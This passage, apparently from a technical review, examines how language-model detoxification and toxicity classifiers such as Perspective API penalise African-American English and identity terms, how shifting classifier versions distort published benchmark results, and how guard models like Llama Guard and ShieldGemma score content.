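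That comparison is unfair because Vaugrante and Hagendorff rescaled the classifiers' probabilities to a 1-to-7 scale of severity. Every reader might give a mildly rude sentence a 3, while a classifier that assigns it a 10% probability of being toxic would score it 1.6, and both could be right.

Small average differences also hide larger errors on single sentences. In 83% of the set-ups for toxicity, the average error per sentence was more than half a point. A scale from -3 to 3 made the models rate sentences 0.31 points too toxic on average, perhaps because zero suggests "neutral". More detailed instructions raised the models' agreement with the human average from an alpha of 0.910 to 0.941. People agreed with each other at only 0.68, but this doesn't make the models better raters than people. Averaging 15 people cancels most of their individual quirks, and by the standard formula such an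 average has a reliability of

$$\frac{15\times0.68}{1+14\times0.68}\approx0.97$$

Because all the sentences were written for the experiment, it doesn't test the few texts that still score high after filtering, which matter most. An obvious next experiment is to have a language model reread those texts, since it would probably recognise that a mention of a spicy beer is not an insult.

Human ratings and a model judge's scores can differ on whether a method reduces fluency. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini gave Llama's texts an average fluency score of 1.46 over the three datasets both before and after the edit. The two human raters, who appear to have used the same scale, gave higher scores throughout, but their scores fell slightly after the edit. With only 60 texts, that decline may be noise.

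## Effects on language by and about minority groups

Human raters noticed almost no loss of quality in detoxified text, but they read only what the models had written. A model that stops writing about mosques or gay couples can still write fluently about other subjects, and someone who reads one text at a time can't notice what is missing. To find such gaps, researchers measure how much detoxification lowers the probability the model assigns to human-written text about those subjects.

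### Perplexity on existing text

For a text $x$ of $T$ tokens, let $p(x)$ be its probability under the base model and $q(x)$ its probability after detoxification. The definition of perplexity gives

$$\frac{\text{PPL}_q(x)}{\text{PPL}_p(x)}=\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)^{1/T}$$

Perplexity is averaged per token, so it makes large drops in a text's probability look small. If perplexity doubles on a 20-token tweet, the detoxified model is about a million times ($2^{20}$) less likely than the original to write that tweet.

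In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 medium: further pre-training on non-toxic text, PPLM, GeDi, and a filter that generates ten continuations and returns the least toxic. All four relied on Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments with toxicity labels.

Xu and colleagues measured perplexity on tweets in African-American English and on equivalent tweets in white-aligned English, the variety associated with white Americans. The tweets come in matched pairs, so a difference in subject can't explain a gap in perplexity between the dialects. They also used another 1,000 tweets that each contained at least one of 26 identity words, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "Latina". They used Perspective to separate toxic tweets from non-toxic ones.

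Perplexity rose steeply on toxic tweets, as intended, but it also rose on harmless ones. PPLM raised it by a factor of 2.1 on non-toxic white-aligned tweets and 4.3 on non-toxic tweets with identity words. For 20-token tweets, the probability of a tweet with an identity word therefore fell by a factor about 1.7 million times larger than that for a white-aligned tweet.

Part of the increase is unrelated to toxicity, because the methods were trained on comments but tested on tweets. This mismatch affects every tweet, though it may do more harm to tweets in a dialect that is rare in the comments. The selection of test tweets probably has the opposite effect, because the identity set excluded harmless tweets that Perspective wrongly scored as toxic. The true gap may therefore be larger than the measured one.

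Stronger detoxification widened the gap in perplexity between dialects. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English. As Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's strength, the ratio rose to almost 400. Perplexity is calculated from an average of logarithms, so a few words with probabilities near zero can account for most of a ratio that large. Xu and colleagues used a strength of 0.3 for their main comparison. At GeDi's default strength of 30, perplexity was nearly infinite.

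### Continuations of tweets in two dialects

Xu and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare continuations. They took the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect, had the models add 30 tokens, and paired each detoxified continuation with one from ordinary GPT-2. For each pair, three workers chose which text was less toxic, more fluent, more on topic and closer in style to the prompt.

The workers found every method less toxic than GPT-2 but usually lower in quality. More than 80% judged GeDi worse than GPT-2 at staying on topic, and the workers rated every method except further pre-training as less fluent than GPT-2. Quality was consistently lower after prompts in African-American English. The largest drop was in staying on topic, where workers preferred GeDi half as often after these prompts as after white-aligned ones. One prompt described confronting a man who was disrespecting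 a woman. GeDi continued the African-American English version with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

The comparison is small. Each pair used one randomly chosen method, so if each prompt appeared in only one pair, each method had about 12 prompts per dialect. The workers may also have been poor judges of style in a dialect they didn't speak. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) notes that people who don't speak African-American English are overrepresented on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the site Xu and colleagues used.

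### How labels come to penalise dialect and identity

The same imbalance affects the training labels. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake its ordinary expressions for abuse. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, summarises the best-known evidence, from Sap and colleagues (2019). Classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in this dialect. When the researchers told annotators a tweet's likely dialect, the annotators became significantly less likely to call it offensive. Since the tweets were the same, part of the bias must come from the annotators.

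In later work by Sap and colleagues (2022), annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African-American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets. All five classifiers tended to predict abuse at substantially higher rates for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in Standard American English. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) cites a finding that up to 46% of harmless texts in African-American English were wrongly labelled abusive.

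Identity words can become signals of toxicity even when every label is right, because people direct so much abuse at minorities. Suppose that 30% of the training comments that mention Muslims are toxic, compared with 5% of other comments. With no other information, an accurate classifier would give a text a 70% chance of being non-toxic if it mentions Muslims and 95% if it doesn't. Those figures suit the comments but not a language model's story about a Muslim neighbour's garden. A method that multiplies each word's probability by the chance of non-toxic text would reduce the odds of the word "Muslim" by about a quarter. GeDi raises that chance to a power, and at its default power of 30 the odds would fall by a factor of

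$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.70}\right)^{30}\approx 9{,}500$$

A modest statistical association between a word and toxicity in the comments can almost eliminate that word from the output. Further pre-training on non-toxic text has the same bias, because labelling dialect and identity words as toxic removes them from the text the model learns from.

### What a filter on finished text hides

Xu and colleagues left their best-of-ten filter, which returns the least toxic of ten continuations, out of the perplexity results because its perplexity equals GPT-2's. The filter acts after the model has computed its probabilities, so it can't change them, but it can still remove a subject from the output. If one in ten continuations mentions a gay character, and the classifier scores all of these as more toxic than the rest, the filter returns one only when all ten draws mention a gay character. The chance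 of that is one in ten billion.

One can instead treat the model and filter as a single system and calculate how likely that system is to produce a given text. Perplexity is still a weak test, because Welbl and colleagues proved a limit on how much rejection sampling can raise it. Even a filter that accepts a particular 20-token tweet once in 100 million draws can raise the tweet's perplexity by at most a factor of 2.5. PPLM, which changes the probabilities at every token, exceeded this limit on the tweets with identity words.

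Welbl and colleagues calculated upper bounds on how much best-of-four sampling increases loss, the average surprise per token. For Wikipedia sentences about six groups of people, the bounds ranged from 0.09 to 0.13 nats. These small, similar bounds don't show that the filter treats the groups equally. Welbl and colleagues point out that loss would rise only slightly even if the classifier flagged every mention of actresses as toxic.

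### Losses by topic and dialect

Filtering the training data has a clearer effect on loss. The model that Welbl and colleagues trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. Loss rose by 0.17 nats (a 19% increase in perplexity) on the documents least likely to be toxic and by 0.9 nats (146%) on those most likely to be. A toxicity classifier built on the filtered model also did slightly worse, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.73 instead of 0.78.

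The researchers compared losses on Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors and about four ethnic groups in the United States. The standard model predicted text about women and men almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, the loss was higher for women than for men. Among the ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering (3.46, compared with 3.68 for European Americans) but the largest increase afterward. Detoxification can therefore create a disadvantage for a group that didn't have one before.

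The dialect comparison used tweets that an earlier statistical model had classified as African-American or white-aligned English with a probability above 0.8. The standard model already had a higher loss on African-American English (5.53) than on white-aligned English (4.77). Only about 0.07% of the documents in its training data are in African-American English. Filtering raised the loss more on African-American English than on white-aligned English. The tweets aren't matched pairs, so their subjects may differ, but Xu and colleagues found the same pattern with matched pairs.

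Perspective gave 27.9% of the African-American English tweets a toxicity score above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the white-aligned tweets. When Welbl and colleagues used the tweets as prompts, Perspective also scored the continuations of the two sets differently, but human raters didn't.

| Model and dialect of prompt | Toxicity probability, Perspective | Average human toxicity rating |
|---|---|---|
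| Standard, African-American English | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| Standard, white-aligned English | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Strictest training data, African-American English | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Strictest training data, white-aligned English | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The human ratings cover 100 texts per row, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, so they can't rule out a small difference. But they don't support the large difference in Perspective's scores.

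Some of the language lost to filtering may be language a model shouldn't write. Welbl and colleagues argue that it isn't safe for a language model to use slurs that members of a group have reclaimed, because the model has no identity, though they accept exceptions for some applications. This argument doesn't apply to harmless sentences about actresses, or to users who get irrelevant replies because of how they ordinarily write.

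### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies still find dialect and identity bias in tools that score or block text. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services with five million queries. The services often relied on words that name a group, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They blocked too many reclaimed slurs and replies that oppose hate speech, but missed hate expressed in coded language.

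*Not Safe for All* (2026) tested safety filters for image generators with prompts in five English dialects. One filter wrongly blocked harmless prompts at a rate 28 percentage points higher for Chicano English than for standard American English. Typing errors of comparable size didn't explain the effect. However, the gaps for Indian English were close to zero.

Reward models, which score answers during chatbot training, are also less accurate on African-American texts. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that their accuracy was four percent lower on average for these texts, according to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026). A dialect bias in these scores could affect a chatbot's training even if its output is not filtered.

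*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current language models tend to underuse the dialect's grammatical features when asked to write in it. The models' texts were likely to contain stereotypes, but expressed them in very positive terms. A toxicity filter would probably let such texts through.

*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) concludes that removing a model's safeguards seems to widen the difference between its answers to different dialects. The paper compared the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B with a version without safeguards, whose answers to questions in African-American English scored 11% higher for ease of reading. But the comparison covers only answers to that dialect, so the gap may not have changed if the version without safeguards writes more simply for everyone.

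### Better labels and less biased classifiers

The most direct remedy is to change the labels. Telling annotators which dialect a text is written in helps, but *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, warns that it can also bring out their prejudices. The survey also describes using GPT-3 to convert tweets from African-American English into white-aligned English and correct the original labels. This requires the conversion to preserve the meaning, including irony and reclaimed words. Hiring annotators who speak the dialect would avoid that problem but cost more.

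Researchers have also tried to train fair classifiers on biased labels. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* uses adversarial training, in which a second network learns to predict dialect from the classifier's internal representation while the classifier learns to make that prediction difficult. The survey reports that a different method, based on how strongly two-word phrases are associated with each label, reduced bias against African-American tweets on two datasets.

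Xu and colleagues called the debiasing methods of 2021 "still far from perfect", citing *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021). They didn't rerun their experiment using a debiased classifier instead, which would have tested their explanation directly. If biased labels cause the losses, a classifier without the bias should narrow the perplexity gap between the two dialects at the same level of detoxification.

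### Different limits for different readers

A further reply is that no single set of labels can suit everyone, so a system should adapt to each reader. Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Global Norm*, tested seven ways of doing this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers from 0 to 100. From these ratings they calculated each user's sensitivity $s_{u,c}$ to six categories of harm, including insults, threats and attacks on identity:

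$$s_{u,c}=\frac{\sum_r d_{u,r}\,\tau_c(r)}{\sum_r d_{u,r}}$$

Here $\tau_c(r)$ is Perspective's score for answer $r$ in category $c$, and $d_{u,r}$ is user $u$'s dislike of that answer, from 0 to 1. The test compared the six scores of each new answer with those of the answer the user had liked best. The table shows how much each method reduced the average difference, and whether its changes were concentrated in the categories each user was most sensitive to.

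| Method | Reduction in error | Matched to the user's categories |
|---|---|---|
| Safety instruction and examples before the prompt | 47.4% | Near chance |
| Shifting the model's hidden states | 34.6% | Better |
| Choosing tokens with Detoxify scores | 33.6% | Better |
| Choosing among finished answers, simple distance | 31.2% | Better |
| Expert and anti-expert prompts | 28.9% | Near chance |
| Choosing among finished answers, distance adjusted for correlations | 28.5% | Better |
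| Rewriting the prompt | 28.4% | Near chance |

The most successful method mostly made answers milder for everyone, and it scored lowest on a test of general knowledge. Results differed by users' race. Adding an instruction and examples worked well for white and mixed-race users, choosing tokens with Detoxify worked well for Asian and Hispanic users, and rewriting the prompt made the match worse for mixed-race users. The groups varied in size, and the whole evaluation used only 200 prompts, each run three times.

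A more basic problem is that the sensitivity formula depends heavily on which answers a user happened to see. Suppose one person rates two answers with toxicity scores of 0.01 and 0.05, and dislikes them by 0.2 and 0.8, for a sensitivity of 0.042. Another person rates answers scoring 0.1 and 0.5, and dislikes them by 0.8 and 0.2. This person's sensitivity is 0.18, more than four times as high, even though they preferred the more toxic answer. Diaconescu and colleagues acknowledge that the profiles may reflect exposure to toxic text or Perspective's biases as much as real sensitivity.

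Letting readers set their own filtering thresholds can't correct how a classifier ranks messages. If a friendly message in African-American English and a real insult both score 0.6, any threshold that allows one allows the other. A reader who wants to allow the dialect but block insults needs a better classifier.

### Whether moral scores share the bias

The moral direction doesn't use toxicity labels, so annotators' mistakes about dialect can't affect it through those labels. But it depends on BERT's sentence embeddings, and Schramowski and colleagues concede that social biases in BERT's training text affect it. In their example, "marry my girlfriend" and "marry my boyfriend" both score close to zero, but one scores slightly higher. This difference doesn't matter when ranking murder against kindness, but a filter with a threshold of 0 would treat the two phrases differently if their scores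 fell on opposite sides of zero.

The main paper reports no test with dialects and leaves social and demographic biases to future work. The matched tweets that Xu and colleagues used would suit such a test, because both versions of a tweet should get the same moral score. If the African-American English versions scored lower, the token filter could be especially damaging to them, because a low-scoring prompt can pull every candidate below the threshold.

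A moral classifier trained on labelled judgements could treat two dialects equally and still judge a kiss between two men more harshly than one between a man and a woman. To test for this, researchers would also need descriptions of the same act involving people from different groups.

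## Audits of the tools that assign the scores

Perspective API supplied most of the toxicity scores in the experiments described so far, so its faults affect nearly all of those results. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, collected 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 61 used Perspective to grade language models, 29 to remove text from training data, and 50 to measure abuse in online discussions. Another 83 tested Perspective against labelled text, and 18 criticised it. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that Perspective was never fit for the central role it came to play. They base their argument on earlier studies and did not run a new test of accuracy. They also concede that Jigsaw published more about its tool than its closed competitors did, which makes Perspective's faults easier to find.

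### What the score measures

Perspective receives a text without information about who wrote it, to whom, or what came before, so the same words get the same score in an attack and in a friendly exchange. Benchmark experiments make this worse by sending only the model's continuation. In Welbl and colleagues' example about poor people, Perspective would score only the harmless words "in nice houses".

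Hartmann and colleagues also cite a finding that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its documentation. Continuations of 20 tokens are far shorter than that, but 1,000 tokens of English usually run to more than 4,000 characters. Yidou-Weng and colleagues tested lookahead decoding on continuations of 1,000 tokens. Unfiltered GPT-2 Large had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.369 on these, slightly below the 0.385 they list for short texts. Such long texts ought to contain more insults, so Perspective may have scored only their beginnings. (It may also be that one insult counts for less in a long text.)

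Jigsaw's definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude or unreasonable and likely to drive people away. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the people labelling the training comments could call a comment toxic if it met either condition. A crude joke that everyone enjoys doesn't fit the definition but could still get a toxic label. The condition about leaving is also doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there, so toxic text can also keep people reading. The condition is also hard to apply when a language model continues a sentence, because there is usually no discussion to leave.

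Researchers also disagree about whether the score is a calibrated probability. Gehman and colleagues treated it as one, but Hartmann and colleagues call it uncalibrated, citing Jigsaw's 2017 documentation, which describes normalising scores on a sample that was half toxic and half non-toxic.

Both descriptions could be accurate, because a score can be a correct probability for one collection of texts and wrong for another. Suppose that a score $s$ is correct on the half-toxic sample, and that toxic texts get the same spread of scores in every collection, as do non-toxic ones. In a collection where a share $\pi$ of the texts is toxic, the probability that a text with score $s$ is toxic is then

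$$P(\text{toxic}\mid s)=\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)(1-s)}$$

If 5% of a model's continuations are toxic, a continuation that scores 0.7 has an 11% chance of being toxic, and one that scores 0.9 has a 32% chance. A continuation that scores exactly 0.5, the usual threshold, is no more likely to be toxic than one picked at random.

Hartmann and colleagues didn't check this against labelled text, and Jigsaw may have changed its procedure between 2017 and the version Gehman and colleagues used in 2020. The disagreement affects toxicity probability, which depends on the 0.5 threshold, and expected maximum toxicity, which averages the scores as if they were meaningful quantities. It doesn't affect rankings of single texts, because the formula never reverses the order of two scores.

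### Scores that changed without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective several times without letting researchers choose or identify a version. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring texts that other researchers had released.

A paper that rescored the RealToxicityPrompts dataset in February 2023 found that about 10,000 prompts that had counted as toxic in 2020 no longer did, while 232 others now did. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49% decrease, but its own counts give 46%. The benchmark's full sentences had been split evenly across four bands, but after rescoring the top band held 5,228 sentences and the bottom one 48,600.

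Many of the largest changes look like corrections. A sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. A prompt containing "bullshitters" rose from 0.10 to 0.78. These are among the ten largest changes in each direction, so they may not be typical. But even if every change was an improvement, scores from before and after the changes aren't comparable.

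GPT-3's expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts was 0.75 in 2020 but 0.62 when the group rescored the same text, according to Pozzobon's (2023) summary of the paper. A detoxification method that did nothing would therefore have appeared to reduce toxicity by 17% if its developers had scored their own output in 2023 and copied the baseline from 2020.

Outdated prompt labels also distort results. Researchers usually keep the 2020 toxic and non-toxic labels for prompts even when they score continuations with a newer version of the tool. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts as well, measured toxicity went back up, especially for toxic prompts. This is presumably because the toxic group then contained only prompts that the newer version still scored as toxic.

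The same problem affected HELM, a public benchmark that ranks language models, within about six months of its launch. HELM added models at different times and kept their old scores. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of all 37 models on the same date. Thirteen models got a different share of toxic texts, and 24 changed rank. In the ranking from least to most toxic, OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd when its share fell from 0.107 to 0.090. The least toxic models hardly moved. The number of rank changes somewhat overstates the problem, because many models had almost equal scores. GPT-J, for example, dropped two places when its share rose from 0.085 to 0.086.

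No single conversion factor can correct old scores, because changes to the scoring tool affected methods unevenly. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored six sets of texts from published work on detoxification. The expected maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a method only a few months old at the time, fell from 0.332 to 0.236. Although its score fell, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to the other methods than it had when it was published, and further pre-training on non-toxic text looked less toxic.

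### Copied scores in a results table

*TRACE Back from the Future* (2025), which introduced the lookahead method TRACE, mixes old and new scores in its main results table. As a result, further training on non-toxic text appears to make GPT-2 Large more toxic, with an expected maximum toxicity of 0.428, compared with 0.385 for the unfiltered model.

According to the TRACE paper's appendix, the figures for further pre-training, PPLM, GeDi and DExperts come from the 2021 paper by Liu and colleagues, where unfiltered GPT-2 Large scored 0.527. The figures for Quark, a training method, come from *Quark* (2022). The TRACE researchers ran direct preference optimisation themselves. They probably ran GPT-2 too, since the appendix lists no source for that row and its figures match none of the older papers.

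A rough repair is to compare each method with the unfiltered score from its own source:

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Unfiltered GPT-2 in the same source | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pre-training | 0.428 | 0.527 | 19% |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.527 | 31% |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.527 | 40% |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.527 | 63% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.180 | 0.385 | 53% |
| TRACE, stronger setting | 0.163 | 0.385 | 58% |

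Further pre-training now reduces toxicity, and Quark now ranks above TRACE. But Quark's lead is unreliable because its developers scored their own texts in 2022 but copied the 0.527 figure from 2021.

The drop from 0.527 to 0.385 almost certainly comes from a change in Perspective. Both papers used 25 continuations of up to 10,000 non-toxic prompts with the same sampling method. GPT-2's text had nearly the same perplexity (25.45 and 25.57) and distinct-2 (0.85 and 0.87) in both papers, so the text had hardly changed.

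Copying scores from earlier papers also led to a mistaken conclusion about fluency. *TRACE Back from the Future* lists a perplexity of 12.47 for Quark, half that of GPT-2, and treats it as a sign of repetitive text. But *Quark* reports a perplexity of 11.31 for unfiltered GPT-2, so on that paper's measure the method raised perplexity by 10%. The two papers must have calculated perplexity differently. Quark's text became somewhat less varied, with distinct-2 falling from 0.85 to 0.80, but its low perplexity isn't evidence of repetition. The same doubt applies to FUDGE, whose perplexity of 12.97 comes from another 2022 paper. The case against direct preference optimisation is stronger, because *TRACE Back from the Future* measured its entropy directly and found a clear drop, from 52.06 to 39.52.

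The 2026 paper by Yidou-Weng and colleagues repeats these rows, including the one for GPT-2, and its figures for a plain hidden Markov model are identical to those for TRACE in 2025. It reports a small improvement, from 0.163 to 0.152, for the context-aware version. That comparison therefore uses scores from two papers published ten months apart, and a change in Perspective could account for the difference.

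### Circular evaluation

Rescoring everything on the same day removes the effect of changes in Perspective, but not the problem of using Perspective both to build a filter and to grade it. In its complete form, the circle has three steps:

1. Perspective scores a large collection of web pages, and researchers train a model only on pages with low scores. Abuse that Perspective misses stays in the training data, and harmless pages that it scores as toxic drop out.
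2. A filter chooses among the model's continuations using Perspective's scores, or those of a classifier trained to imitate Perspective. It repeats many of the same mistakes.
3. Perspective grades the output. The abuse it missed before gets a low score again, and the loss of harmless text that it wrongly scores as toxic counts as an improvement.

Suppose that a model writes 100 continuations, six of which are insults. Perspective scores four of the insults and two harmless texts as toxic. A filter that uses Perspective removes those six texts and leaves 94. By Perspective's scores, toxicity has fallen from 6% to zero. But two insults remain among the 94 texts, so the true rate has fallen from 6% to 2.1%. The measured reduction also includes the removal of two harmless texts.

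*Quark* uses Perspective's toxicity scores both to train GPT-2 Large and to test the result. It generates continuations with the model, scores them with Perspective, and sorts them by score into five equal groups. It then trains the model to produce text like each group's when given that group's marker, with a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. For the test, the researchers added the least toxic group's marker to every prompt and scored the continuations with Perspective. Toxicity probability was 0.035, compared with 0.520 for unfiltered GPT-2.

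When the researchers also asked people to compare pairs of texts, raters found Quark less toxic than GPT-2 in 21% of pairs and more toxic in 7%, so Quark did reduce real toxicity. But they found no difference between Quark and further pre-training, judging each less toxic in 12% of pairs, although Perspective gave further pre-training a toxicity probability ten times as high (0.360). This doesn't prove that Perspective exaggerated the difference. If every prompt carried the same risk, those probabilities would mean that 1.8% of single continuations from further pre-training were toxic and 0.14% of Quark's, a difference that comparing single pairs would hardly detect. On story-writing prompts, raters found Quark less toxic than every method it was compared with.

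Most experiments contain only part of the circle:

| Method | What guided it | Main grader | Other check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pre-training | Perspective | Perspective | Human raters |
| Quark | Perspective | Perspective | Human raters |
| TRACE | Classifier trained on Perspective's scores | Perspective | GPT-4o-mini |
| TIDE | Perspective | Perspective | Detoxify |
| DExperts | Comments labelled by people | Perspective | Human raters |
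| Rejection filter of Welbl and colleagues | Separate BERT classifier | Perspective | Human raters |
| Moral direction | Embeddings of chosen verbs | Perspective | None |

Liu and colleagues trained the two experts in DExperts on comments that people had labelled, so Hartmann and colleagues are wrong to list it among the methods that learned from Perspective's scores. Liu and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its annotators did, and as non-toxic if none did. DExperts still isn't fully independent of Perspective, which graded its output, because the comments came from a competition run by Jigsaw, Perspective's developer.

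Welbl and colleagues' rejection filter uses a separate classifier, though their most strictly filtered training data depends on Perspective. The moral direction is the most independent of Perspective because it uses no toxicity labels. Its measured reduction in toxicity therefore can't come from copying Perspective's errors, although the two may share some biases, such as a tendency to penalize unpleasant words.

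Replacing Perspective with another classifier doesn't make an evaluation independent if the new classifier both guides the training and evaluates the result. In the Georgia Tech experiment, GPT-2's improvement on science fiction was much larger when measured by the moral classifier that had guided its training than when measured by human labels.

TRACE's second judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated sets of 25 continuations from Gemma 2B on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings for non-toxicity rose from 4.39 without a filter to 4.69 with TRACE and 4.65 with direct preference optimisation, so the improvement isn't limited to Perspective's scores. The judge also rated the text from direct preference optimisation as the most fluent, at 3.94 compared with 3.76 for the unfiltered model. That doesn't fit the paper's suggestion that the text's low perplexity was a sign of unnatural writing.

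### What the closure means for old results

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will remain active until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw won't offer direct help with moving to another tool. It stopped considering requests for higher usage limits in February 2026. Comparing an old method with a new one fairly requires scoring both methods' texts with the same version of Perspective, which nobody will be able to do after the closure. Researchers who still have texts from earlier experiments can rescore them until then.

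Hartmann and colleagues have preserved some of Perspective's scores. Between 22 May and 28 August 2026, they scored 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets for toxicity and five related attributes, such as threats and insults. Because Perspective has no public version number, they recorded the time of each query. The archive contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, which users must find in the original datasets. Some texts may no longer be available.

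The archive is more useful for studying Perspective than for comparing filters. It has 198,231 records from RealToxicityPrompts, about two per prompt, which is consistent with storing each prompt and its human continuation but too few to include 25 model continuations per prompt. It has no separate entries for DExperts, GeDi or Quark. One standard test of a detoxification method on 10,000 prompts produces 250,000 new texts, and the archive can't be used to score any of them. It also can't be used to recover the versions of Perspective that produced the 2020 and 2021 results.

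Researchers can compare the Perspective scores published in 2020 with those from 2026 to measure how much the tool's scoring of the same sentences changed. They can also run a new classifier on the archived datasets to find where it disagrees with Perspective. Training the new classifier to match the archive would make its scores appear consistent with the old ones, but it would also reproduce Perspective's errors.

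### Open classifiers as replacements

Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, avoids the problem of unannounced changes because anyone can keep a copy of one version and run it again years later. It therefore suits comparisons within a study, if the researchers score every method's texts with the same version. They can't add its scores to a table of Perspective results, because a score of 0.5 may not mean the same thing on both classifiers.

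Detoxify and Perspective probably share many errors, because Detoxify's developers trained it on data from three competitions run by Jigsaw, which also developed Perspective. This makes Detoxify a weaker check on Perspective and limits the evidence from Saglam and Kalogerias's second test, in which Detoxify's scores also indicated that TIDE reduced toxicity. The developers warn in their documentation that Detoxify tends to score swearing as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent, and that it may be biased against vulnerable minorities. Detoxify covers seven languages, while Perspective covers 18.

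OpenAI's free moderation service would again make researchers dependent on one company. The service has 13 fixed categories, and OpenAI can change which model its default name refers to. Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma have downloadable weights and let researchers write their own definition of harm. The results then depend on the wording of that definition, so a study has to publish it along with the model version. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier offers both a fixed version and a clearly stated scope. They didn't test any of these tools on filtered text.

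They recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open classifiers reported alongside them. Even a modest number of labels can correct a classifier's average. Suppose that it scores a share $r$ of all texts as toxic, and that the labels show it catches a share $t$ of toxic texts and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones. The true share of toxic texts is then

$$\pi=\frac{r-f}{t-f}$$

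If a classifier flags 1.6% of texts ($r$), catches half of the toxic ones ($t$) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones ($f$), the true share of toxic texts is 3%. Researchers would have to label new samples for each filter, because filtering removes the toxic texts that are easiest to recognise and so lowers $t$. They would also need many more labels after strong filtering, because when nearly all the flagged texts are false positives, $r$ and $f$ are almost equal, and a small error in $f$ can greatly change the estimated share.

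## Filters around deployed models

The filters that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic document for their products use a separate classifier to check the conversation for prohibited content, rather than reweighting words as the model writes. The classifier is often itself a language model, called a guard model, and it works from a written list of prohibited content, such as hate speech or instructions for making weapons. Developers usually also train the chatbot to refuse many harmful requests. Most published measurements of these filters come from the companies that built them.

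### From a written policy to a probability

*Llama Guard* (2023), the paper on Meta's guard model, divides a policy into a taxonomy of risks and a set of guidelines for separating acceptable from unacceptable text in each category. The paper offers its taxonomy only as a sample because companies have no common standard.

Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) gives the calculation in full. The program shows the guard model one rule, such as a ban on promoting hatred of people for their race or religion, along with the user's question and the chatbot's answer. It then asks whether the answer breaks the rule and requires a reply starting with "Yes" or "No". The score comes from the probabilities that the guard model gives to those two words. With $\ell$ for the logarithm of each probability,

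$$P(\text{violation})=\frac{e^{\ell(\text{Yes})/T}+\alpha}{e^{\ell(\text{Yes})/T}+e^{\ell(\text{No})/T}+2\alpha}$$

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.06 and "No" has 0.90, the score is 0.06 with $T=1$ and $\alpha=0$, the settings in Google's tests. Raising $T$ to 2 gives 0.21, and raising $\alpha$ to 0.1 instead gives 0.14. Both changes pull the score towards 0.5, which helps if the guard model is overconfident.

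ShieldGemma covers sexual content, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, violence and profanity. It scores text against each rule separately, and the highest score is the overall verdict. Google trained it on 10,500 examples, most of them written by language models and each labelled by three people. To keep the model from treating identity words as signs of abuse, Google also copied some examples, replaced the name of one group with another's, and kept the original labels. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) moderates images.

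OpenAI's moderation endpoint returns a confidence score from 0 to 1 for each of its 13 categories, plus an overall flag, according to the *Moderation* guide. Developers can't rewrite the policy behind the endpoint. OpenAI advises them to treat the scores as signals rather than automatic decisions to block.

### How well guard models detect harm

Google compared ShieldGemma with other guards by the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the guard catches. The area averages precision over all levels of recall, so a perfect guard scores 1.

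| Guard | OpenAI's test set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion parameters | 0.907 | 0.782 |
| Llama Guard, first version | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| OpenAI's endpoint, older version | 0.856 | 0.588 |

Google measured its own model and copied the other rows from earlier papers. The 10.8% improvement it claims over Llama Guard is a difference of 10.8 points between the two averages. All three guards did worse on ToxicChat, a set of chatbot prompts labelled for toxicity. Part of the drop may come from mismatched policies, because even a guard that applies its own rules perfectly will not always match labels based on different rules.

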